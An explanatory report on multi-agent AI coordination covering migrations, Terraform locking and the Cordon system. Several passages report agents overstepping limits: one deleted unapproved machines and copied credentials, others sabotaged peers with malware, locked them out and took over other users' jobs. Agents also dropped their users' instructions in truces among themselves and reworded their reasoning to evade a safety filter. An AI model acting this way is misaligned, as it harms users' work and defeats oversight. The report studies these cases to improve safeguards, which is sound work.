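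Putting each agent's name in its branch name would prevent the rejected pushes, but it wouldn't help with the more serious problem, which is that 18 agents had probably all decided to start with the same part of the game. Giving each agent a different first task would help with that.

For some jobs, though, assigning the work in advance has a drawback. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to compare two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A group of 45 agents that chose where to look and shared their findings found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens.

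The independent agents had been told to look in the main code, but about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the main code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text, so the group's advantage came largely from being free to search elsewhere. Letting agents choose their own work is also safer in a search than in a building project, because agents that only look for flaws don't break each other's work.

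### A thousand agents in one repository

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team that did finish its project. In November 2026, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents formalized the theorem in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Anthropic then moved them to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones, so they could look up which pieces were ready to prove. Each statement had its own file that compiled independently, so many agents could work without editing the same files.

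The November team had only general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine and git branch, and submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch. The agents needed separate machines because more than half of the trials with 100 agents on a single machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted.

The agents also shared a database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. Anthropic chose a standard SQL database partly because its transactions can handle writes from 1,000 agents at once. One agent led 999 helpers, but nobody told it how to divide the proof.

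The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how the plan developed. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and completed work. It then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each of the 60 statements. After about 27 minutes, the agents had proved three. The lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

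The helpers gradually began creating their own subtasks and claiming them without waiting for the lead. For the hardest statement, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion, about 750 helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours.

The lead's first plan lasted less than half an hour, so the team owed much of its success to being able to change the plan. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well. Once a statement is written in Lean, another agent can build on it without knowing how it is proved, and Lean rejects any proof that doesn't match the statement. The team also started with the list of 60 statements, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier project, so people and earlier agents had already done part of the dividing.

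Teams of this size are also writing ordinary software, which rarely has such exact boundaries. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that more than 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days.

Newer models may also need less help organizing themselves. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve goals together. These agents create their own structure for each task, whereas OpenAI's 2025 designs relied on a formal hierarchy.

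## Databases, migrations and machines that others are using

A team that divides its code perfectly may still share one test database, one cloud account and one production server. Most of the safeguards described so far work because source code is easy to copy, merge and restore.

Copying, merging and undoing changes are all harder with a live database than with a git repository. The database may be too large to copy for every agent, and each copy would contain customers' personal data. If customers place orders in one copy while an agent changes another, the two are hard to combine, because most databases have no equivalent of git's three-way merge. Restoring last night's backup undoes an agent's mistake, but it also deletes today's orders.

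Changes to live resources also take effect for everyone at once. An agent that renames a column in a shared database immediately breaks every program that uses the old name, whereas renaming a function on its own branch affects nobody until the merge.

### Two migrations numbered 42

Suppose a shop's database has applied migrations 1 to 41. Its `customers` table has a `country` column, which is blank for some early customers, all of them American. Agents A and B work in separate worktrees, and each writes the next migration:

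- A's `42_fill_country` writes "US" wherever the country is blank.
- B's `42_add_currency` adds a `currency` column and fills in "USD" for every customer whose country is "US".

Each agent tests its migration on a database that has reached number 41, and both tests pass. The files have different names, so git merges them without a conflict. The result for an early customer now depends on which migration runs first:

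| Order | Country | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | US | USD |
| B, then A | US | blank |

The migrations run without an error message in either order, and neither agent tested them together. If A had renamed the `country` column, B's migration would have failed if it ran second, and that failure would have been easy to notice.

The problem is that both new files depend on number 41 and neither mentions the other. The shared number is harmless in itself. Django's migrations also have numbers, but according to its documentation they are only for developers' reference. Django requires each migration to have a different name, and each file lists the migrations it depends on.

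### How Alembic detects and repairs the split

Alembic, a migration tool for Python programs, treats this situation as a branch in the migration history. Each of its migration files has an identifier and names the migration before it. A file that no other file names as its predecessor is a "head", and a simple history has exactly one. Alembic's *Working with Branches* describes what happens after a merge leaves two:

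1. The command `alembic upgrade head`, which normally brings a database up to date, stops with an error because "head" is now ambiguous. It applies neither migration.
2. `alembic heads` lists both.
3. `alembic merge heads` creates a new migration that names both as its predecessors.
4. `alembic upgrade head` now applies the two migrations, followed by the new one.

The new file that Alembic creates for a merge contains no database instructions by default. It joins the two lines of history but doesn't specify which runs first. In the documentation's examples, Alembic applies the same two migrations in one order after a merge and in the opposite order without one.

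The merge file is a good place for a repair, because it always runs after both predecessors. In the shop, it could contain:

```
UPDATE customers SET currency = 'USD'
WHERE country = 'US' AND currency IS NULL;
```

The early customers then get the right currency in either order. Alembic recommends limiting merge files to this kind of reconciliation. Somebody still has to notice that the two migrations affect each other, because the error appears for any two heads, even if the migrations are for unrelated tables.

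The error message also includes a quicker option, `alembic upgrade heads` (with an s), which applies both migrations without joining them. An agent trying only to clear the error may well choose it. The database then records two current versions, and the next attempt to create a migration fails until somebody merges the heads or specifies which one to build on. A merge queue can prevent this by running `alembic heads` on the combined code and rejecting a pull request that produces a second head.

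### Forcing migrations into one order

Some teams prefer to keep the migration history linear. *Introducing django-linear-migrations* (2020) describes an add-on that stores the name of the latest migration in a file called `max_migration.txt`. If A and B each add a migration on their own branch, both branches change that file. Whichever branch merges second has a textual conflict, so its agent has to place its migration after the other one. The add-on is designed to cause this conflict because git can't detect the competing migrations on its own.

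Danjou's library takes the migration order from git instead. Danjou explains in *Fixing Alembic's Multiple Heads Problem with Git* that it replaces the fixed predecessor in each file with a function that works out the predecessor from the commit history. This removes the multiple-heads error, but Danjou points out that it can't resolve conflicts in content, such as two migrations that add a column with the same name. In the shop example, it could make matters worse by removing an error that might have led someone to compare the two migrations.

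An agent can also edit its migration by hand to follow the other one. In Alembic, this is safe only if no database has run the edited migration yet. The database stores just the latest version it has reached, so if B's test database has already run B's migration and B then edits it to follow A's, Alembic will treat the database as having both and never apply A's. A merge file avoids this because A's migration remains a separate head that the database hasn't reached.

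Whichever method a team uses, it helps to have a single process apply migrations to the shared database, one at a time and only from `main`. Agents can then write and test migrations without having permission to run them on anything that others use.

### A migration in the middle of a test run

Worktrees don't separate databases. If A and B have the same database address in their `.env` files, A can change the structure of the database while B is testing against it:

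| Time | What happens | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | B starts its tests | They pass at first |
| 10:03 | A renames `country` to `country_code` | |
| 10:04 | B's next test reads `country` | The database reports that the column doesn't exist |
| 10:10 | B changes its code to use `country_code` | The tests pass |
| 10:15 | A finds a mistake and reverses its migration | B's code now fails |

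B can't easily find the cause because its own files haven't changed and A's migration exists only on A's branch. B's most recent edit looks like the most likely cause, so B may spend a long time debugging correct code.

Giving each agent its own database solves this. The harness creates an empty database for each worktree, runs that branch's migrations and loads a small set of test data, so the database matches the code in that worktree.

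Some database services offer branches, which can be used for tests that need realistic data. A branch starts out sharing the original database's stored data and saves only what changes afterwards. Ten full copies of a 200-gigabyte database would take up 2 terabytes, while ten branches that each change one gigabyte would add about 10 gigabytes. After testing a migration on a branch, agents normally submit the migration and discard the branch rather than merging its data back. Branches of a production database contain real customers' details unless the team masks them first.

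A private database can't reproduce the load on the shared one. A migration that takes a second on a thousand test rows may lock a table of a hundred million rows for minutes, making every program that needs it wait. To rename a column, a careful team adds a column with the new name, keeps both filled until every program has switched, and then removes the old one.

### What a transaction adds

A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail, and other users don't see a half-finished result. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can include most structural changes in a transaction. If A runs a migration in a transaction and the third step fails, PostgreSQL undoes the first two, so nobody has to repair a half-changed table.

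A transaction wouldn't have saved B's tests, however. A's rename succeeded completely, and it took effect for B as soon as it did.

A database also holds locks on the changed rows or tables until the transaction ends, so, as with a claim, an agent should decide everything first and send the whole transaction in a single tool call.

### What a Terraform lock prevents

Cloud servers, storage and networks raise similar problems. Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes them according to configuration files. It keeps a record of what it manages, called the state. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the existing resources and lists the changes Terraform would make, and `terraform apply` makes them.

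HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that an apply locks the state, makes the changes, saves the new state and releases the lock. If another agent tries to apply in the meantime, Terraform reports an error and exits. HashiCorp's *State Locking* explains that the lock keeps two runs from writing to the state at once and possibly corrupting it.

Some backends that store Terraform state don't support locking, and an agent can turn locking off with `-lock=false`. The `force-unlock` command removes locks that a failed run has left behind, and HashiCorp warns against using it on anyone else's lock. The command requires the lock's unique ID, which prevents an agent from removing the wrong lock by accident, but an agent that has the ID can still remove a lock while its holder is working.

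### Why an earlier plan can be stale

Terraform doesn't hold the lock between planning and applying, when a person may be reviewing the plan. Each version of the state has a serial number that goes up with every change. Suppose A and B both plan from version 7:

| Time | What happens | State version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A saves a plan | 7 |
| 10:02 | B saves a plan | 7 |
| 10:10 | A applies its plan | 8 |
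| 10:20 | B's user approves, and B tries to apply | 8 (Terraform rejects B's plan) |

B gets the lock, but its plan is out of date. A reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform saves the state's serial number in the plan, along with an identifier for that series of states, and both must match the latest state when the apply begins. This is optimistic concurrency control, with the serial number as the version marker.

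An agent can also make its own plan stale. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user gets the stale-plan error for a plan they are applying themselves, and again after the apply fails. An apply that fails partway has usually changed something already, so the agent needs to make a new plan rather than retry the old one.

HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, because a review is wasted if the plan goes stale. If approval takes 20 minutes, this limits the whole team to three plans an hour. Splitting the infrastructure into smaller configurations, each with its own state, lets more plans proceed in parallel. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, automatically discards stale saved plans, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

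The version check compares only Terraform's own records. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket with a different tool. Terraform's recorded state hasn't changed, so Terraform accepts the plan, starts the upload and gets an error because the bucket no longer exists. Terraform doesn't automatically roll back an apply that fails partway, so in a larger plan, any changes made before the error would remain.

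In the tutorial, a new apply then detects that the bucket is missing and recreates it. That is the right repair for an accidental deletion, but if a colleague deleted the bucket on purpose, the agent has reversed the colleague's decision, as a coding agent does when it reverts a user's edit. Terraform lists such outside changes before it asks for approval, but with `-auto-approve` nobody has to read the list. HashiCorp recommends manual review whenever Terraform can make destructive changes, unless the team can tolerate downtime.

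Planning again just before applying reduces the risk, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises rechecking the final plan because other changes may have altered its effect. The `-refresh=false` option makes this check less reliable because Terraform then ignores changes made outside Terraform.

Even a fresh Terraform plan doesn't show how people are using a server. Suppose a plan deletes a server, and a colleague starts a six-hour calculation there while the plan is awaiting approval. The calculation doesn't change the version of Terraform's state, so once the plan is approved, Terraform deletes the server and the calculation is lost.

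### Cordon and transactions for whole tasks

An agent's task may combine file edits, shell commands, messages and calls to online services, and no database transaction covers all of these. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. Changes to files go into a private copy. The agent's later steps use that copy, but nobody else's do.
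2. Actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message, wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which earlier results each later step used.
4. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the complete set of changes against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the team's policy.
5. If the check passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

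Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a password-like key, summarizes the log, and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message could leak the key. In another, a routine cleanup stays inside the permitted directory but deletes far more files than the policy allows.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each with a hidden risk of this kind. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defenses modelled on existing products stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the types of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other types. When the user approved every flagged action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

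They also compared ways of undoing a failed step, using 15 trials of scripted failures:

| Method | Leftover differences (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The plain git commands left untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions, which caused the last three failures. Cordon only has to discard the agent's private copy.

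None of these tests has two agents changing the same resource, so they cover undoing one agent's mistakes but not resolving conflicts between agents. The outbox could also create a new kind of staleness. If an agent writes "the server is still down" at 10:00 and Cordon releases the message at 10:20, an engineer may have repaired the server in between. Cordon would need to check that the facts behind a message are still true before sending it.

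The outbox is also awkward when the agent needs a reply. For example, an agent that creates a cloud server needs the server's address to configure it, but can't get the address while the creation request is waiting. Splitting the job into two transactions would solve this, but then Cordon could no longer undo the first part by discarding it. Chen and colleagues say that once an action has reached the outside world, Cordon can only record it so that someone can compensate for it.

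### The wrong virtual machines

Cordon's rules tie each human approval to a specific object, action and period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an internal incident that shows why such limits matter. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, called 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. The model couldn't find those names in one namespace (a group in which each name refers to one thing), and it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking.

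On those machines, the agent killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees. It stopped after the user objected, and it later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost. The summary comes from OpenAI's automated monitor and doesn't establish whether any work was lost or whose it was.

The agent had at least two warnings. A missing name could mean that the machines were in another namespace or that someone had already deleted them, and neither would justify picking different machines. The active processes were also evidence that somebody was using the replacements. OpenAI's training against reverting user edits covers a different situation, where the agent finds changes in the files it is working on.

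OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehavior to the model's eagerness to finish and its assumption that an action is allowed unless clearly forbidden. To estimate how often it happens, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue internal coding sessions from partway through, with another model simulating the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI says the absolute rate remained low, and cautions that its internal sessions differ from those of its customers. It also found that the effect could be stronger when the model's instructions emphasized persistence.

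A deletion command that accepted only the identifiers the user had approved would have prevented the substitution, provided the agent had no other way to delete machines. A request to delete machine 5 would have returned an error, whatever the model had concluded. In another case on the same card, GPT-5.6 Sol was keeping a job running, but the job couldn't read its cloud files, so the model searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine without authorization.

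### What an agent can check before deleting

An exact identifier guarantees that the agent deletes the machine the user named. But the user may not know that a colleague has started using it, so the agent should check for signs that others are using the machine before it runs a destructive command.

| What to check | How | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | `ps aux` | A job that starts tonight |
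| Open connections | `ss -tn`, or `pg_stat_activity` in PostgreSQL | A program that connects once a day |
| Uncommitted files | `git status --ignored` in each working copy, and `git stash list` | Files outside any repository |
| Recent activity | Logins, file dates and cloud logs | Finished results that someone plans to collect |
| Named owner | Labels on the resource | People who use it but don't own it |

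Commits that exist only on that machine matter too. `git log --branches --not --remotes` lists commits on local branches that no known remote branch contains. Owner labels are useful only if they lead to a person. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the `Owner` label on each server is a project name, so an agent would still have to find out whom to ask.

A running process doesn't always mean that someone is using a machine. Backup and monitoring programs run on machines that nobody has used for months, so an agent that refused to delete any machine with a running process would keep these unused machines. But an agent that can't explain a process should ask about it before stopping it, because the process may belong to another agent with a conflicting task, as in the server experiment in the next section.

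A colleague may also log in between the check and the deletion. The agent can remove most of that risk by blocking new logins, checking again, and only then deleting.

### A colleague who needs it tomorrow

People may rely on a resource without leaving any trace that a check would find. A colleague may be planning to use a test server for a demonstration tomorrow, or an accountant may need a database table once a year. A single check is likely to miss infrequent use. If a job runs for one hour every 30 days, the chance that it is running at a random moment is 1 in 720, or about 0.14%. Searching the past week's logs raises the chance of finding it to only about 23%.

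The agent can find some of these cases by asking the owner, because people know their own plans. For the rest, it can choose a reversible action. Instead of deleting a virtual machine immediately, it can save a snapshot of the disk, shut the machine down, tell the owner, and schedule the deletion for 35 days later. If a monthly job needs the machine, the job will fail within that time and someone can switch the machine back on. Similarly, the agent can rename a database table and wait instead of deleting it.

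Shutting a machine down still kills whatever is running, and a disk snapshot doesn't preserve work held only in memory, so the earlier checks remain necessary. The team also pays to store data that it may never need. Immediate deletion is fine for a test database the harness created an hour ago and can rebuild from scripts. For a machine the agent didn't create, a month of disk storage usually costs far less than reconstructing a colleague's work.

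## Agents given incompatible tasks on one system

An agent that checks who else is using a machine can often do its job without harming other users' work. But sometimes two people give their agents tasks that can't both succeed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduces a study of risks from groups of AI agents, calls this kind of failure "conflict" and reserves "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal. Most of the accidents in earlier sections were miscoordination, and a file containing both edits would have satisfied everyone.

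### Why locks and merges can't choose between goals

Suppose agent A's user wants a timeout of 60 and agent B's user wants 45.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Lock | A writes 60 and releases the lock, then B takes it and writes 45 |
| Version check | B's first write fails, so B rereads the file and writes 45 |
| Separate worktrees and a merge | Git reports a conflict, and someone has to choose a value |

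With the lock or the version check, A may reread the file before finishing, find 45 and change it back. B can then do the same. None of these writes is a lost update, because each agent read the latest version before changing it. The outcome is also serializable, since it matches the two agents taking turns. But one user doesn't get what they asked for, whichever agent goes last.

An agent that resolves a merge conflict knowing only its own user's request will probably choose that user's value. A planner that handed out both tasks could notice the contradiction beforehand, but two people who start their agents separately have no common planner.

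### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested this kind of conflict in August 2026, in the same report as the game-building swarms. Three copies of one Claude model ran in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server). Anthropic told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the agents initially knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each one for four hours.

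The agents also had root access to the shared machine, which let them change anything on it, including each other's accounts.

Most of the work was compatible, since three agents can write three new backends side by side. The conflict arises when each tries to make its own version the live one. Suppose the Rust agent switches the service to Rust and later finds it running in Go. To the Rust agent, it looks as if someone has undone finished work, so it switches the service back. The Go agent then has the same experience, and each sees the other's repair as an attack.

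All the models quickly assumed that others were impeding them on purpose. They first protected their own versions, then turned to sabotage, stopping each other's programs and disguising their own code. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out of the machine. Anthropic describes some of the code the agents deployed as self-replicating malware.

At least some agents recognized the possible harm. A Mythos Preview agent reasoned that removing the others' access could hurt "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

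### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one refuse to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

| Model | How episodes ended | When they ended |
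|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not settled | Dozens still unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Some truces, with apologies | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Some truces, including some that followed force | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% truces, including some that followed force | Mostly within two hours |

For Mythos 5, 98% is about 118 of the 120 episodes. That is very consistent, but it measures only how the episodes ended. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out, then later restored their access and agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces even though the other agents could do nothing on the machine during the lockout. According to Anthropic, Mythos-class models often managed to lock others out before they resolved a conflict productively, so greater ability also let them use force sooner.

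Anthropic attributes the older models' worst behavior to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. The conflict tended to end well when an agent realized that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then left apologies in commit messages or text files, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

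### Truces that leave out the users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed among themselves to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the winner. The Rust agent proposed such a contest after concluding that Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing measurements that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely, and gave up their users' instructions without asking the users.

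*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the agents dropped two of the three users' requests in an agreement the users had no part in. A user may have chosen Go because everyone on the team knows it, and a speed test doesn't address that reason. The contest was still much better than hours of sabotage. If the losing versions stay on their branches and the agents report what happened, a person can reverse the decision fairly easily.

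Anthropic counts a contest and a request for human help as the same outcome. A more useful measure for users would be how often each user got what they asked for or agreed to give it up.

Training agents to concede more readily could also make them more likely to follow other agents into harmful behavior. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. Anderson wants agents to keep to their assigned task when a group goes wrong, without taking extreme measures to complete it, but thinks the field is far from knowing how to balance the two.

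### Evidence from ordinary use and other models

The migration experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen, because Anthropic created one in every episode and gave the agents the access they needed to fight. Each episode also used three copies of the same Claude model. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so a group with one more aggressive model might reach one far less often than three copies of Mythos 5.

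Anthropic says behavior it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment. It doesn't name the case, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a likely candidate from internal use. A faulty setup sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an online service. Many of them stopped the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own.

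These agents were solving mathematics problems, and their tasks were compatible. Some of them wrongly thought that an automated safety filter was stopping their processes because of words in their reasoning, so they changed their wording, which could not have helped. Separate directories and separate request limits would probably have prevented the episode.

Anthropic found only one such case and rates the behavior as very rare, below 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. That rate covers all kinds of internal work, most of which probably didn't involve agents accidentally sharing a directory, so it is weak evidence about the risk when they do. The case is also a reason not to rely on the 98% truce rate from staged conflicts, since it involved the same model.

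*Worse Together* provides evidence from other companies' models. In one of its simulations, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent, and the agents share an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. The study counted how often an agent stopped another user's job, or cut its resources to zero, without agreement or notice.

| Model | Jobs taken over per episode |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
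| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 |
| Two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max | 3.9 to 7.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the tested models, judged whether the other user had consented. Episodes with takeovers usually produced more valuable work in total than other episodes of the same scenario. Stopping a minor job to make room for an urgent one can be the right decision for the group, but in these cases nobody had authorized the agent to make it.

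### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can also obstruct each other without touching anyone else's work. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

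Frequent requests make sense for each agent separately. As a simplified model, suppose that places open at random moments and go to whoever asks next. If agent i sends requests at rate rᵢ, its chance of getting the next place is

rᵢ ÷ Σ rⱼ,

where the sum covers all the agents. Ten agents that each ask once a minute have a 10% chance each. If one of them switches to 30 requests a second, or 1,800 a minute, its chance rises to 1,800 ÷ 1,809, about 99.5%. When the other nine do the same, everyone is back at 10%, but the system now has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of 10.

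Copies of one model are especially likely to end up there because they tend to make the same choices. The figure of 2.4 million comes from a single run, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than a typical result.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends that the system limit how often each agent can ask. A first-come, first-served queue would also remove the incentive to ask repeatedly, since asking again wouldn't move a job forward. Neither the limit nor the queue establishes which jobs matter most when there isn't room for all of them.

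### Identifying the other writer

An agent that finds its work reversed would be less likely to suspect an attacker if it could see who made the change and why. The tool that switches the live backend could require a short record, such as "Go version, for the payments team, at the request of its manager". The Rust agent would then know that the change came from a different instruction, and whom to ask about it.

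The migration experiment did not compare agents with and without such a record. The nearest test is in *Worse Together*, which let some teams send messages. For the shared budget, the table compares the value of the completed work with the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
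| One agent serving every user | 64% | 32% |

Direct messages helped a lot here, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as a single agent that knew everyone's needs. In a simulated clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models. Agents probably need to know about each other to settle a conflict, but that knowledge doesn't determine which agent should give way.

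### Stopping after repeated reversals

An agent could also have a rule to stop changing the shared system, keep its work on its own branch and report the problem if its change is undone twice without explanation. It shouldn't need to work out whether the cause is a hostile program, a colleague or an automatic restore, because trying to override any of them is a poor response until a person has investigated.

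In the migration experiment, this rule would limit each agent to two attempts at switching the live service, or six in total. Without it, the older models were often still making competing switches after four hours.

However, if the rule is in the prompt and only the Rust agent follows it, that agent withdraws while the others carry on, so the most cautious agent's user loses out. Anthropic would record this as passivity if all but one agent withdrew. The tool that switches the service could instead apply the rule to everyone by refusing further changes after the language has gone back and forth a few times. Neither the migration experiment nor *Worse Together* tested a rule like this.

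Removing root access would make it harder for agents to use force against each other, because an agent with an ordinary account can't disable anyone else's. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, recommends giving agents only the access they need, isolating them from core systems and reviewing logs. These are standard security measures, but the experiment didn't test them either. Even without root access, agents that can all replace the backend could keep overwriting each other's changes.

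### Asking someone with authority over both tasks

Somebody eventually has to decide which language the backend will use, and an agent's own user is often the wrong person to ask. The Rust agent's user will probably ask for Rust again, and the other two users will probably repeat their own requests. The question should go to someone whose decision binds all three, such as the person responsible for the backend.

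That person needs enough information to decide quickly. A useful message might read: "Three agents have instructions to move this backend to Rust, Go and TypeScript respectively. I have stopped switching the live service. The Rust version is finished on its own branch. Which version should go live?" Meanwhile, each agent can keep building and testing its version. The live service should stay on the version its owner last approved, which in the experiment was the Python version.

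Some of the agents in the migration experiment asked for a human without being told to, usually after they had done damage. Anthropic reports that these requests were part of how truces came about, but it didn't test whether asking earlier would have prevented the sabotage.

Better evidence supports settling priorities before the agents start. In the merge-queue simulation from *Worse Together*, teams of four Claude Opus 5 agents merged 81% of the achievable value when left to themselves, and teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged 78%. The researchers then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that announced which pull request to drop. Both models reached 97%, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent serving all four users. Opus 5 did about as well when given the order of priority without a lead agent.

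The test had only five runs in each of three scenarios, and most of the users could still get what they wanted, whereas at most one could in the migration experiment. Even so, a stated priority worked because it established whose task came first, which the agents couldn't settle fairly among themselves.

These situations may become more common as companies release tools that bring several people's agents into one workspace. The summary of *Worse Together* mentions OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates, and Slack Code, which brings agents from several companies into a team's channels. The owner of a shared backend could let every agent build and test a new version but keep sole permission to switch the live service. Contradictory instructions would then produce three finished branches, and the old backend would keep running until the owner decided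 what to do with them.
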